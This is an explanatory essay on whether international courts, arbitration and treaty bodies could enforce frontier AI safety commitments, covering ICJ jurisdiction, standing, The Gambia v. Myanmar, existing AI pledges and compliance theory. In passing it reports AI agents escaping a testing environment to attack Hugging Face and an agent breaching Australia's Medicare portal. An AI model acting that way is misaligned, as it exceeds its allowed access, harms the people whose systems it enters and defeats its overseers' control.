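# Could international dispute settlement bodies enforce commitments on frontier AI safety?

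## How international courts and tribunals work, and who enforces their rulings

International dispute settlement is the set of procedures states use to resolve legal disagreements without force. Some end in adjudication, a binding ruling by a court or an arbitral tribunal. In others, a committee of treaty members looks into a complaint and tries to bring the offending state back into compliance. States have used these procedures in disputes over borders, fishing rights, tariffs, pollution and genocide, but no tribunal has ruled on a promise about the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. States and companies have made such promises, and some people want to put them into a treaty. Somebody would then have to decide whether a party had broken it and what should happen next.

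Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A state making a safety commitment about these systems might promise that nobody on its territory will train a model with more than a fixed amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. It might promise that developers will test models for dangerous abilities before release, or that it will report serious incidents to other governments. It might also promise that developers will guard their model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model.

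"Enforcing" a commitment of this kind can mean three things: finding that a state has broken it, ordering a remedy (for instance, that the state stop the breach or pay for the damage), or making an unwilling government comply with that order. Inside a country, judges do the first two, and bailiffs and police do the third. International judges also find breaches and order remedies, but they have no bailiffs or police to make governments comply.

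### The forums

The best-known forum is the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the United Nations' main court, which began work in 1946. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect its fifteen judges to nine-year terms. The Court can hear a dispute on any question of international law, according to the *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014), a guide for diplomats by the Swiss foreign ministry and six other governments.

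Only states can be parties to cases at the ICJ, but companies build most frontier AI systems. A government with a complaint against a developer would therefore have to sue the developer's home state for failing to regulate or supervise the company as the treaty required.

In ad hoc arbitration, the two states choose their own arbitrators, agree on the procedure and pay for the proceedings, whereas the UN bears the running costs of the ICJ. The FDFA handbook describes ad hoc arbitration as flexible and quick but costly. Specialised tribunals, such as the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg and the panels of the World Trade Organization (WTO), handle one branch of law. Their members know the field, but the tribunals can rule only on the treaties that states have assigned to them.

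Many treaties also have their own council or committee of delegates or experts from the member states. For example, the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can ask a member state to explain its conduct and correct any problems. Such a body can act before anyone files a lawsuit, but its members usually answer to governments and may vote as those governments want.

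### Consent

Unlike a national court, an international court has jurisdiction, the power to hear a case, only if the states concerned consent. A Security Council recommendation that two states take their dispute to the ICJ does not replace that consent, as the Court held in its early *Corfu Channel* case. States give consent in three main ways.

A state can declare in advance that it accepts the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has accepted the same obligation. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) counts seventy-four states with such declarations. States can attach exceptions. Canada's declaration, reproduced in the Dutch government's treaty database Verdragenbank, lists several and reserves the right to add to them at any time with immediate effect. A more serious limit is that neither the United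 States nor China has a declaration in force, so this route is closed for a dispute between them about AI. The United States appears only in brackets in the United Nations list of declarations because it withdrew its declaration in the 1980s. In 1972 the People's Republic of China disowned the declaration that the Nationalist government had made in 1946.

The most important route to jurisdiction for a future AI treaty is the dispute clause, the article that sets out how, and before whom, the parties settle disputes about the treaty. Hundreds of treaties have a clause that gives jurisdiction to the ICJ. *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals* (Vermeer and Akande, 2019) found that such clauses have brought the Court more of its work than declarations have. A state that would never accept the Court's authority in general may accept it for one treaty.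 It may also try to join the treaty without the clause by entering a reservation, a statement that it does not accept a particular article. The drafters of an AI treaty would therefore have to decide whether to include a dispute clause and whether to let states opt out of it.

The remaining route is a special agreement, in which two states jointly send an existing dispute to the Court. This suits neighbours who want a boundary settled and would accept either outcome. A government seems unlikely to sign one after a rival has accused it of running a secret training programme.

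An advisory opinion needs no defendant and so avoids much of the problem. The General Assembly, the Security Council or another authorised UN body asks the ICJ for an opinion on a legal question. The opinion is normally not binding, although a few treaties, such as the constitution of the International Labour Organization, make it so. Governments still take these proceedings seriously. Garay and colleagues counted 117 states that had made written submissions in at least one of three recent advisory cases, on climate change, the Chagos Archipelago and the occupied Palestinian territory. The General Assembly could request an opinion on frontier AI without the agreement of the states that host the developers.

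### Who may sue

Even when states have consented to a court's jurisdiction, the claimant must also have standing, the right to bring this particular claim. Standing is usually simple to establish because the claimant is the state that suffered the injury. It may be harder to establish in AI safety cases. If a government lets a company train a model far above an agreed compute limit, every other party to the treaty faces a somewhat greater risk, but none of them may yet be able to point to any damage.

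Under some treaties, certain duties are owed to all the parties together (*erga omnes partes*), so any party may sue over a breach, even if the breach did not harm it directly. The ICJ first upheld standing on this basis in 2012, in Belgium's case against Senegal. The leading example is now *The Gambia v. Myanmar*. In November 2019 The Gambia, a small West African state, sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over the army's attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The victims were not Gambians, and those who fled had gone mainly to Bangladesh.

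Myanmar objected that only an injured state could sue. It also argued that any right The Gambia had to sue depended on Bangladesh's, and that Bangladesh could not sue because it had entered a reservation to the Convention's dispute clause (Mondaq, *The Gambia v Myanmar*). In 2022 the International Court of Justice rejected the objection by fifteen votes to one, according to the law firm Fietta's summary. The Court held that the influx of refugees into Bangladesh did not affect the right of all other parties to assert the common interest, so it did not need to consider the reservation.

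The reasoning goes back to a 1951 advisory opinion. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the Court held that states gain no individual advantage from the Genocide Convention and share one common interest, the prevention of genocide. It is uncertain how far this reasoning applies to AI. A treaty on compute limits would also protect a common interest, but it would create many individual advantages and disadvantages, since each state would give up something that its rivals might keep. Judges could therefore decide that the reasoning does not cover such a treaty. The drafters could remove the doubt by stating in the treaty that each party owes its duties to all the others.

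### From application to judgment

*The Gambia v. Myanmar* also shows the order of steps in a case and how long they take. The dates below come from *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, a page by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), the UN body that collects evidence of the crimes.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| The Gambia files its application | 11 November 2019 |
| The Court orders provisional measures | 23 January 2020 |
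| The Court rejects Myanmar's objections to jurisdiction and standing | July 2022 |
| Myanmar files its last written argument | December 2024 |
| The Court hears witnesses and oral argument | 12–29 January 2026 |
| The Court gives judgment | 19 November 2026 |

The Court moves faster on provisional measures, which are binding interim orders that protect the parties' rights until the final judgment. A claimant must show a real and imminent risk of harm that a later judgment could not repair. The Gambia got its order against Myanmar after 73 days. Ukraine, which sued Russia two days after the invasion of February 2022, got one in under three weeks. Lawyers disagreed for decades about whether states had to obey these orders, until the Court ruled in 2001 that they do, in *LaGrand* (Germany v. United States). States have since sought them more often. Garay and colleagues count eight such orders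 in the year to July 2024, compared with ten in the Court's first fifty years. States obey them less reliably than final judgments. In 2026, the Court found that Myanmar had violated the part of The Gambia's order that required it to preserve evidence.

A judgment of the International Court of Justice cannot be appealed, and it binds only the parties to the case. The Court's judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) addresses breach and remedy in separate chapters. *Myanmar becomes first state found responsible for genocide by UN court* (Bragg, 2026) reports that the Court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had meant to destroy the Rohingya. The Court also found that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide and to punish those who committed it. These findings on prevention and punishment are closer to what an AI case would look like, because most AI safety duties would also concern a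 government's failure to control and prosecute other people.

The judges ordered Myanmar to pass legislation that gives full effect to the Convention, investigate and where warranted prosecute suspects, guarantee that the violations will not recur, let displaced Rohingya return safely, and compensate them. The Court left the amount of compensation to a later phase of the case and gave Myanmar two years to report on the steps it has taken. Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig point out in *Reparation for the Rohingya* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Court had never before ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, allowed for such requests in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, but conceded that this went somewhat beyond existing law.

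Hofbauer and Janig notice a second change. In earlier cases the Court presumed that a losing state would act in good faith, so it seldom asked for guarantees against repetition. This time it weighed the nature of the duty, the gravity of the breach and the risk of repetition, and did not invoke the presumption. But when The Gambia asked for an order that Myanmar grant citizenship to all Rohingya, the judges considered that this went too far.

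In an AI case, the equivalent remedies might be orders to halt a training run, delete a model or admit inspectors. No court has had to decide whether it could issue such orders.

### When the loser refuses

The day after the judgment, Myanmar's government called it unfair and a "great disappointment" (AFP, *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair*, 2026). Human rights groups were already asking governments for sanctions (PBS News, *Rights groups urge sanctions after ICJ finds Myanmar guilty of genocide*, 2026), because the Court has no power to enforce its orders. About 1.2 million Rohingya refugees were still in Bangladesh. Moffett (2026), in *Repairing a Genocide*, calls the ruling a landmark for survivors and expects that turning it into actual redress will be the harder task.

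The UN Charter requires every member to comply with the International Court of Justice's decision in any case to which it is a party. If a state does not comply, Article 94(2) allows the other party to go to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary" recommend or decide on measures to give effect to the judgment. The Council does not have to act, and Garay and colleagues report that it has never used this power. Each of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a resolution, including one that would enforce a judgment against itself. The leading frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so in the disputes that would matter most, the losing state could probably veto enforcement of the judgment.

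That leaves the other states to apply pressure themselves. Most simply, a government may cut aid, refuse visas or stop buying from the offender, where no treaty requires otherwise. It may also take countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would normally be unlawful but are allowed as a way to make another state stop a breach. Suppose one state has promised in a trade agreement to keep selling chip-making equipment to another, and the buyer then ignores a ruling on its compute limit. The seller might suspend the sales until the buyer complies. It would first have to demand compliance, and its response would have to be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.

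An injured state may take countermeasures. In 2001 the International Law Commission deliberately left open whether the other parties to the treaty may do so too, which matters for AI safety because there may be no injured state. Garay and colleagues argue that they may. In their view, the ban on war only works if states have a peaceful way to settle disputes, so a state that defies the ICJ wrongs every other state, and all of them may respond with countermeasures. They also propose that states coordinate through the General Assembly and block a defiant state's candidates for election to the Court. The ICJ has not adopted this proposal. Of the objections they discuss, unequal power seems the most serious for AI. The harm countermeasures do depends on how much the states imposing them can withhold, and few countries can withhold much that the United States or China could not replace.

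A treaty can also set its own penalties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, member states can suspend the rights and privileges of a party that does not correct a violation, and the WTO can authorise a member that wins a dispute to raise tariffs against the loser. These penalties don't go through the Security Council, so no permanent member can veto them there. They work only if membership brings benefits that can be taken away, so an AI treaty would need to offer more than a list of prohibitions, such as access to advanced chips or to other members' safety research.

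Finally, a ruling can damage a government's reputation. When a respected court rules against a government, it becomes harder for that government to maintain that it kept its word, and its critics at home and partners abroad have a finding to cite. This pressure varies, and a government that already expects condemnation may not feel it much. Myanmar's report on its restitution measures is due by November 2028.

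## What existing AI commitments say about disputes

An international court can rule only on a legal duty that one state owes to others. Governments and companies have made many promises about advanced AI since 2023, but most create no such duty, and none gives the ICJ or an arbitral tribunal jurisdiction over a breach.

| Text | Who makes the promise | What they promise | Where someone could raise a breach |
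|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 states and the EU | To identify shared risks and develop policies on them | At later meetings |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies at first | To publish safety frameworks and hold back models that are too risky | In public only |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (September 2024) | States that ratify it, and the EU if it does | To keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | In negotiations or at the Conference of the Parties |
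| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (created August 2025) | Nobody | Nothing: the panel assesses evidence and governments discuss it | At the Dialogue, as a topic for debate |
| US–China understandings (September and November 2026) | The two governments | To talk about AI risks and incidents, and to keep humans in major military decisions | In the talks themselves |
| White House accord (September 2026) | 6 companies | To set up internal controls, audits and board oversight | Before the company's own board |
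| EU AI Act (2024) | Nobody: the law binds companies that supply the EU market | To test the most capable models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents | Before the European Commission, then the EU's courts |

### Promises between governments

The EU and twenty-eight states, including the United States and China, adopted the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to work together on the risks. They set no limit on what anyone may train, and each government remained free to choose its own policy.

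An informal title would not by itself prevent a court from treating such a text as binding. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the ICJ treated the signed minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers as a treaty because they recorded definite commitments. In 1974, it found that France had bound itself merely by announcing publicly that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests. Both cases involved specific commitments. The governments at Bletchley promised little more than to keep working on the problem, and it is hard to imagine conduct that would clearly break that promise.

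The recent understandings between the United States and China have the same weakness. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its AI work to a country it was ahead of, according to *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (Associated Press, in the Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions. Neither side has explained how this will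 work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Reporting through an incident channel could become a legal duty if the two governments wrote down what they must report and how quickly. After the Chernobyl accident, states did this in the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which obliges a party to warn others at once of a radioactive release that may cross its borders. The treaty also provides for arbitration or a case at the ICJ if a dispute arises, but it lets parties opt out of those procedures, and the United States and China both did.

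The UN's new AI bodies have no power to hear complaints. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of forty scientists to assess the evidence on non-military AI and an annual Global Dialogue where governments discuss it. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the panel released a preliminary report. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions.

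Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the Dialogue's work on safe AI with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, reports that 170 countries took part. In Finlay (2026), *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, the two explain that scientists and diplomats still have no structured way to talk to one another. The co-leads want independent tests of new systems against agreed thresholds before release, and a common UN safety baseline that draws on existing texts, including the Seoul commitments. They do not propose a body to hear complaints, but a baseline that most governments had endorsed would help a future court decide what a careful government ought to do.

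### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on AI is a binding treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its dispute clause requires parties that disagree to seek a settlement through "negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice", which may include the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the treaty's member states. Because the parties have to choose the means together, no state can take another to court under the treaty unless the other agrees when the dispute arises.

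The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed the convention when it opened for signature in September 2024. China took no part in the negotiations. A state that signs a treaty is not obliged to carry it out until it also ratifies it. The convention needed five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

The exceptions are wide even for a state that ratifies. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For frontier AI, the research exception could matter as much as the security one, because a developer may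 train a dangerous model and keep it in-house.

The convention also lets each party choose whether to apply the treaty's duties to private companies directly or take other measures to address the risks. Parties must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and regularly after that, so other governments can at least question a state about its choices.

### Promises by companies

The Seoul commitments are more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. Sixteen companies initially made them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework setting the threshold at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that threshold. However, each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it.

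The most recent promise of this kind dates from 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's new term for AI. The text fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

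- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes making sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

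Auditors report the problems they find to the company's own board, and the accord does not require anyone to report them further. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The accord sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it.

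Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a formal version of industry self-regulation. The text does mention that laws or regulations may follow, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

National law may still apply to a company that breaks a commitment. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and breaking a public promise may count as one. But Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that Trump left out the Commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, naming only the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Private plaintiffs can also sue. OpenAI faces a class action in California over a July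 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Duball, the plaintiffs rely on a state law against unauthorised access to computers, which applies whether or not a company has signed a safety pledge.

A foreign government has much weaker legal grounds for a claim. International law holds a state responsible for what its officials and agencies do, and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A private developer that makes its own decisions falls outside these categories, so an American company could break its Seoul promise without the United States breaking any of its own.

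Trump's part in the White House accord does not change this. In a 1952 ICJ case against Iran over the nationalisation of a British oil company, the United Kingdom relied partly on a concession that Iran had signed with the company. The Court held that the concession was a contract between a government and a foreign company, not a treaty with the United Kingdom, so it could not give the Court jurisdiction. The White House accord is an even weaker basis for an international claim, because all six companies are American and no foreign state took part.

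The position would be different if a state had accepted a duty to supervise its companies. The law of the sea has an example. A private company may mine the deep seabed in international waters only if a state sponsors it, and the sponsor must ensure that the company follows the rules. In a 2011 advisory opinion, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea explained that the sponsor must pass suitable laws and take reasonable steps to enforce them. It is responsible if it fails to do so, but it is not liable for every violation by the company. An AI treaty could work the same way. If a state had promised to make its developers submit to independent audits and then let one refuse, another party could bring a claim about the government's failure.

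### How the EU enforces duties on companies

The EU avoids this problem by placing duties on the companies themselves. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model that poses a "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

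The European Commission can demand documents, test the model and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge a fine before the EU's courts in Luxembourg, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. If the provider still doesn't pay, national authorities can collect the money under their ordinary rules for enforcing debts, a step that international courts lack.

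Other countries could not easily copy this in a treaty. The EU's members have spent decades giving powers to common institutions, and neither the United States nor China has shown any wish to do the same for AI. The Act also has limited reach. A company that trains a model abroad and keeps it off the EU market largely avoids these duties, and the Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

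### Suing under existing law

A state might try to bring an AI case without a new treaty. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, *Information Age*, November 2026). If Australia sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for failing to supervise OpenAI, the case would end before the judges considered the facts, because the United States, unlike Australia, no longer accepts the Court's general jurisdiction.

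The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration in force accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. This is somewhat relevant to frontier AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But the declaration excludes disputes with present and former members of the Commonwealth, so Australia, Canada and India could not use it. The British government could also easily amend it to exclude disputes about AI, as it did for nuclear weapons after the Marshall Islands sued the United Kingdom over nuclear disarmament in 2014. The Court dismissed that case in October 2016, and within five months the government had excluded most disputes about nuclear weapons.

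A claimant could look instead for a dispute clause in another treaty that binds both states, but the judges could then consider only breaches of that treaty. Ukraine sued Russia under the Genocide Convention after the 2022 invasion. In February 2024 the Court held that it could decide whether Ukraine had committed genocide in the east of the country, as Russia alleged, but not whether the invasion itself was lawful, because the Convention does not regulate that question. Similarly, a state might bring a dispute about AI hardware to the World Trade Organization, as China did over American controls on chip exports, but the panel would examine the trade restriction and not the safety of anyone's models.

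### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

Even without a treaty, every state has some duties under customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states consistently do and accept as law. One is to take care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states. In the classic case, fumes from a private company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farmland and forest across the border in Washington State in the 1920s and 1930s. The United States and Canada agreed to arbitrate, and in 1941 the tribunal held Canada responsible and set rules for running the smelter. The tribunal limited the principle to harm of "serious consequence" that the claimant proves by clear and convincing evidence.

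This is a duty of due diligence, so a government must make a proper effort but does not have to guarantee success. The duty also covers procedure. When Argentina sued Uruguay over a pulp mill on their shared river, the ICJ found in 2010 that Uruguay had broken its treaty duty to notify Argentina properly before authorising the works, but did not find that the mill had polluted the river unlawfully. This suggests that in an AI case, a claimant might more easily prove that a government skipped a required notice or assessment than that its lax supervision caused a particular harm.

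Applying the customary duty to AI would require a creative reading of the law. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only harm through "physical consequences". A model that escapes a test environment and steals data abroad may have no such consequences. UN government experts agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts by computer, but they presented this as a voluntary norm. The Australian prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, so that incident would probably also fail the test of serious harm. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals or a power grid would be a much stronger case.

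Voluntary promises could matter indirectly. If the leading developers have all agreed that outside auditors should check their controls, a government that requires no audits will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. The case against that government would still have to go before a court with jurisdiction, or at least a body willing to consider it.

### An advisory opinion on the climate model

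An advisory opinion avoids the problem of jurisdiction, and the ICJ's July 2025 opinion on climate change is the obvious model. After a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, the General Assembly asked the Court in March 2023 what duties states have to protect the climate and what follows if they break them. The judges answered unanimously and on several points went further than large emitters wanted.

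The Court rejected the argument, made by some of those governments, that the climate treaties contain all the relevant law. It held that the customary duty to prevent serious harm also applies to the climate, binds states outside the treaties, and requires a stringent standard of care. A state may break this duty by licensing or subsidising fossil fuel production, or by failing to regulate private companies, for example by not limiting their emissions. A state in breach must stop, and may owe compensation if the claimant shows a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the damage. The Court also considered that states owe these duties to the international community as a whole, so even an uninjured state may demand that the breach stop.

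Much of this reasoning would apply to frontier AI, which also poses risks that cross borders, that private companies mostly create, and that governments can influence through regulation. The General Assembly could request an opinion on what states must do to prevent serious harm from the most capable AI systems developed on their territory. An answer like the climate opinion would establish that the developers' home states already have a duty to supervise those companies, whether or not a treaty requires it.

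However, the judges in the climate case could rely on decades of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose main conclusions governments had approved line by line. There is no comparable body of agreed science on whether a frontier model could cause a catastrophe. The UN's AI panel might eventually build one, but its first report dealt largely with harms already visible. Without agreement on the danger, the Court might fall back on general statements about due care that every government could claim to satisfy. Timing is also a problem, because the climate opinion took 28 months from request to answer, and an opinion on AI that took as long might describe models that developers had already replaced.

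Events since July 2025 give some support to both sides of the argument. Vanuatu returned to the General Assembly to seek a resolution on putting the opinion into practice, but in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the UN's framework convention on climate change. Under the Court's reasoning, the customary duty still binds the United States, but no state can sue it at the ICJ over that duty unless it consents.

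Realists, who think states follow international law mainly when it serves their interests, would expect this. The states that campaigned for the opinion wanted emissions cuts anyway, while a powerful state that did not want them was free to walk away. The critique is strong for the United States and China, but it does not fit every case. In 2019 the Court advised that the United Kingdom should end its administration of the Chagos Archipelago as rapidly as possible. The British government at first rejected that conclusion. In May 2025 it signed a treaty to hand the islands to Mauritius, but kept the use of the military base on Diego Garcia, which it cared about most.

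Frontier AI is probably more like nuclear weapons than like the Chagos islands or the climate, because governments see it as a source of military power. In 1994 the General Assembly asked the ICJ whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was lawful, despite opposition from the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France. In 1996 the judges could not agree on whether a state might use them when its survival was at stake, but they held unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and conclude those negotiations. Every state that had nuclear weapons then still has them.

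## Why a state might obey a ruling that nobody can force on it

Governments often obey international rulings that go against them. Scholars explain this in several ways, and they disagree about whether obedience on easy matters predicts obedience on hard ones. A treaty that slowed frontier AI development would require much more of governments than most treaties do.

### Reciprocity, retaliation and reputation

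In *How International Law Works* (2008), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman assumes that states are selfish and have no particular affection for international law. The political scientist Thompson sets out three reasons for such states to comply anyway. They fear that others will stop cooperating in return (reciprocity), they fear punishment (retaliation), and they need to look trustworthy to find partners for later agreements (reputation).

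Reciprocity works best between two states. If China trained a model above an agreed limit, the United States could stop observing the limit too. In a treaty with many members, that response would also put the states that had complied at risk. Retaliation can target the violator alone, for instance by cutting off chip sales, but it also hurts the state that retaliates, so each member would rather leave it to another. Guzman accepts that both tools are weak in such treaties, according to the Opinio Juris blog post *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008). The post goes further and doubts that reciprocity, retaliation or reputation explains compliance with treaties such as the one that created the International Criminal Court.

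Reputation therefore matters a great deal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a case in which the NATO members and China have signed a cap on training compute, and no party can switch off another's data centres. A breach would do the great powers only minor material harm, so reputation would be their main reason to comply. A good reputation would be most valuable if countries with advanced AI still gained from trading with countries without it, which Finke calls uncertain.

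A tribunal can make reputation matter more. Helfer and Slaughter point out in *Why States Create International Tribunals* (2005) that breaches are often hard to detect or open to dispute. A court that investigates and names the violator removes much of that doubt. But a state may have several reputations, and Helfer and Slaughter cite work by George Downs and Michael Jones suggesting that the damage from one violation does not spread across the whole legal system. A government caught cheating on AI might still find partners for a fisheries agreement, and might decide that a military advantage was worth the loss of trust.

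### Breaches that nobody planned

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally intend to keep their treaties, though they admit that nobody can prove this. They argue that negotiators spend years fitting a treaty to their governments' interests, and that officials then follow the rule because reopening the question takes time and effort. An official who proposes an outright violation also has to persuade many colleagues. In this "managerial" view, most breaches come from ambiguous wording, from governments that lack the means to do what they promised, or from the time needed for the social and economic changes a treaty requires.

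The wording of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union left room for dispute. The treaty allowed certain radars only on the periphery of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some up to 400 kilometres from its border, where their compliance was arguable, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and some observers thought the American silence had encouraged it. In the 1980s, a special legal unit at the Pentagon checked that American missile-defence tests complied with the treaty. The unit applied its rules conscientiously, but they were secret, and Soviet lawyers had not seen them.

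A compute limit would leave similar gaps. A developer might train a model just below the limit and later improve it with a second large run, and the treaty might not make clear whether the two runs count together. A tribunal could settle that, and a government that had acted in good faith could accept the answer without giving up much.

The point about capacity also applies to AI. Chayes and Chayes give the example of a promise to cut sulphur dioxide, where the polluters are power stations and drivers, so the government needs laws, inspectors and technical expertise to keep the promise. A promise that developers will test their models similarly depends on private companies, and a government may employ nobody who could check the tests. When a state fails because it lacks capacity, advice and technical help would probably do more good than punishment.

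The managerial view is much less useful for explaining a secret training programme, because a government that hid a data centre from inspectors would understand the treaty and be able to obey it.

### Shallow promises

A good compliance record may only show that states promised little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate this with school orchestras. Orchestras that have cut rehearsals may play as few wrong notes as those that have not because they have switched to easier pieces, so a school board member who compares only wrong notes could mistakenly conclude that rehearsals are useless. States also choose what to promise, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everyone to break.

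Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, several well-known successes look modest. SALT II, the 1979 US–Soviet arms agreement, allowed the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70%. States made most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals required by the Montreal Protocol before they had ratified it.

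In a simple model, Downs and colleagues show why deeper commitments need harsher punishment. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. The more they agree to cut, the more each could gain by cheating, and this gain grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. To sustain a cut of 5%, each side must threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods after a violation. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently sustains a cut of only about 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper commitments on AI would also need harsher punishment.

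The record of one demanding treaty fits this argument. In 1922, the main naval powers agreed in Washington to limit their warships. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, and Japan built a cruiser 20% larger than it had announced. Vague wording or a lack of capacity can't easily explain these violations, because the governments deliberately built the ships too big.

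Arms control also offers some counterevidence. The INF treaty abolished a whole class of US and Soviet missiles, and START cut warheads by about 40%, though neither treaty provided for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the cuts look deep only compared with what the Soviet Union would have built had it survived. That seems plausible for START, but less so for the INF treaty, which the Soviet Union signed in 1987, four years before it collapsed.

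The depth of an AI treaty would depend on what developers already planned to do. If it banned only training runs larger than anyone intended to attempt, every party would comply, but their compliance would reveal little. A limit that stopped the next planned generation of models would be a real test. Chayes and Chayes argue that a loose agreement can lead to more serious work on a problem, which is a fair answer to part of this criticism. The Bletchley Declaration may yet do that, but governments' compliance with it would be weak evidence of whether they would obey a compute cap.

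### Which treaties need a tribunal, and what kind

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos reported in 2007 that about half of a random sample of international agreements had a dispute clause. These clauses were more common where states were strongly tempted to cheat, were uncertain about the other parties' actions or the future, or wanted to bind themselves now because they expected to be tempted to break their commitments later. A frontier AI treaty would have all of these problems. Her findings suggest that its drafters would have good reason to include a dispute clause, though her data on what treaties contain don't show whether the clause would work.

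States would also have to decide how much control to keep over the judges. Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, argue that states should keep a lot. In their account, a tribunal is useful because it gives two governments neutral information about disputed facts or law, and the loser will comply only if the ruling leaves it better off than a breakdown in relations would. Arbitrators who want to be hired again have a reason to issue rulings the loser will comply with, whereas judges with fixed terms may follow their own ideals or consider the interests of other states.

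To test whether independence makes tribunals more effective, Posner and Yoo gave each tribunal a point for each of five features: jurisdiction without fresh consent, no right for a party to have a judge of its own nationality, a permanent bench, fixed terms, and a right for other states to intervene. They compared the scores with how often states used the tribunals and obeyed them. At the ICJ, for example, they put compliance at 40% where the Court's jurisdiction rested on general declarations and 72% where states had consented for a particular dispute or treaty. They concluded that independence did not help and possibly did harm.

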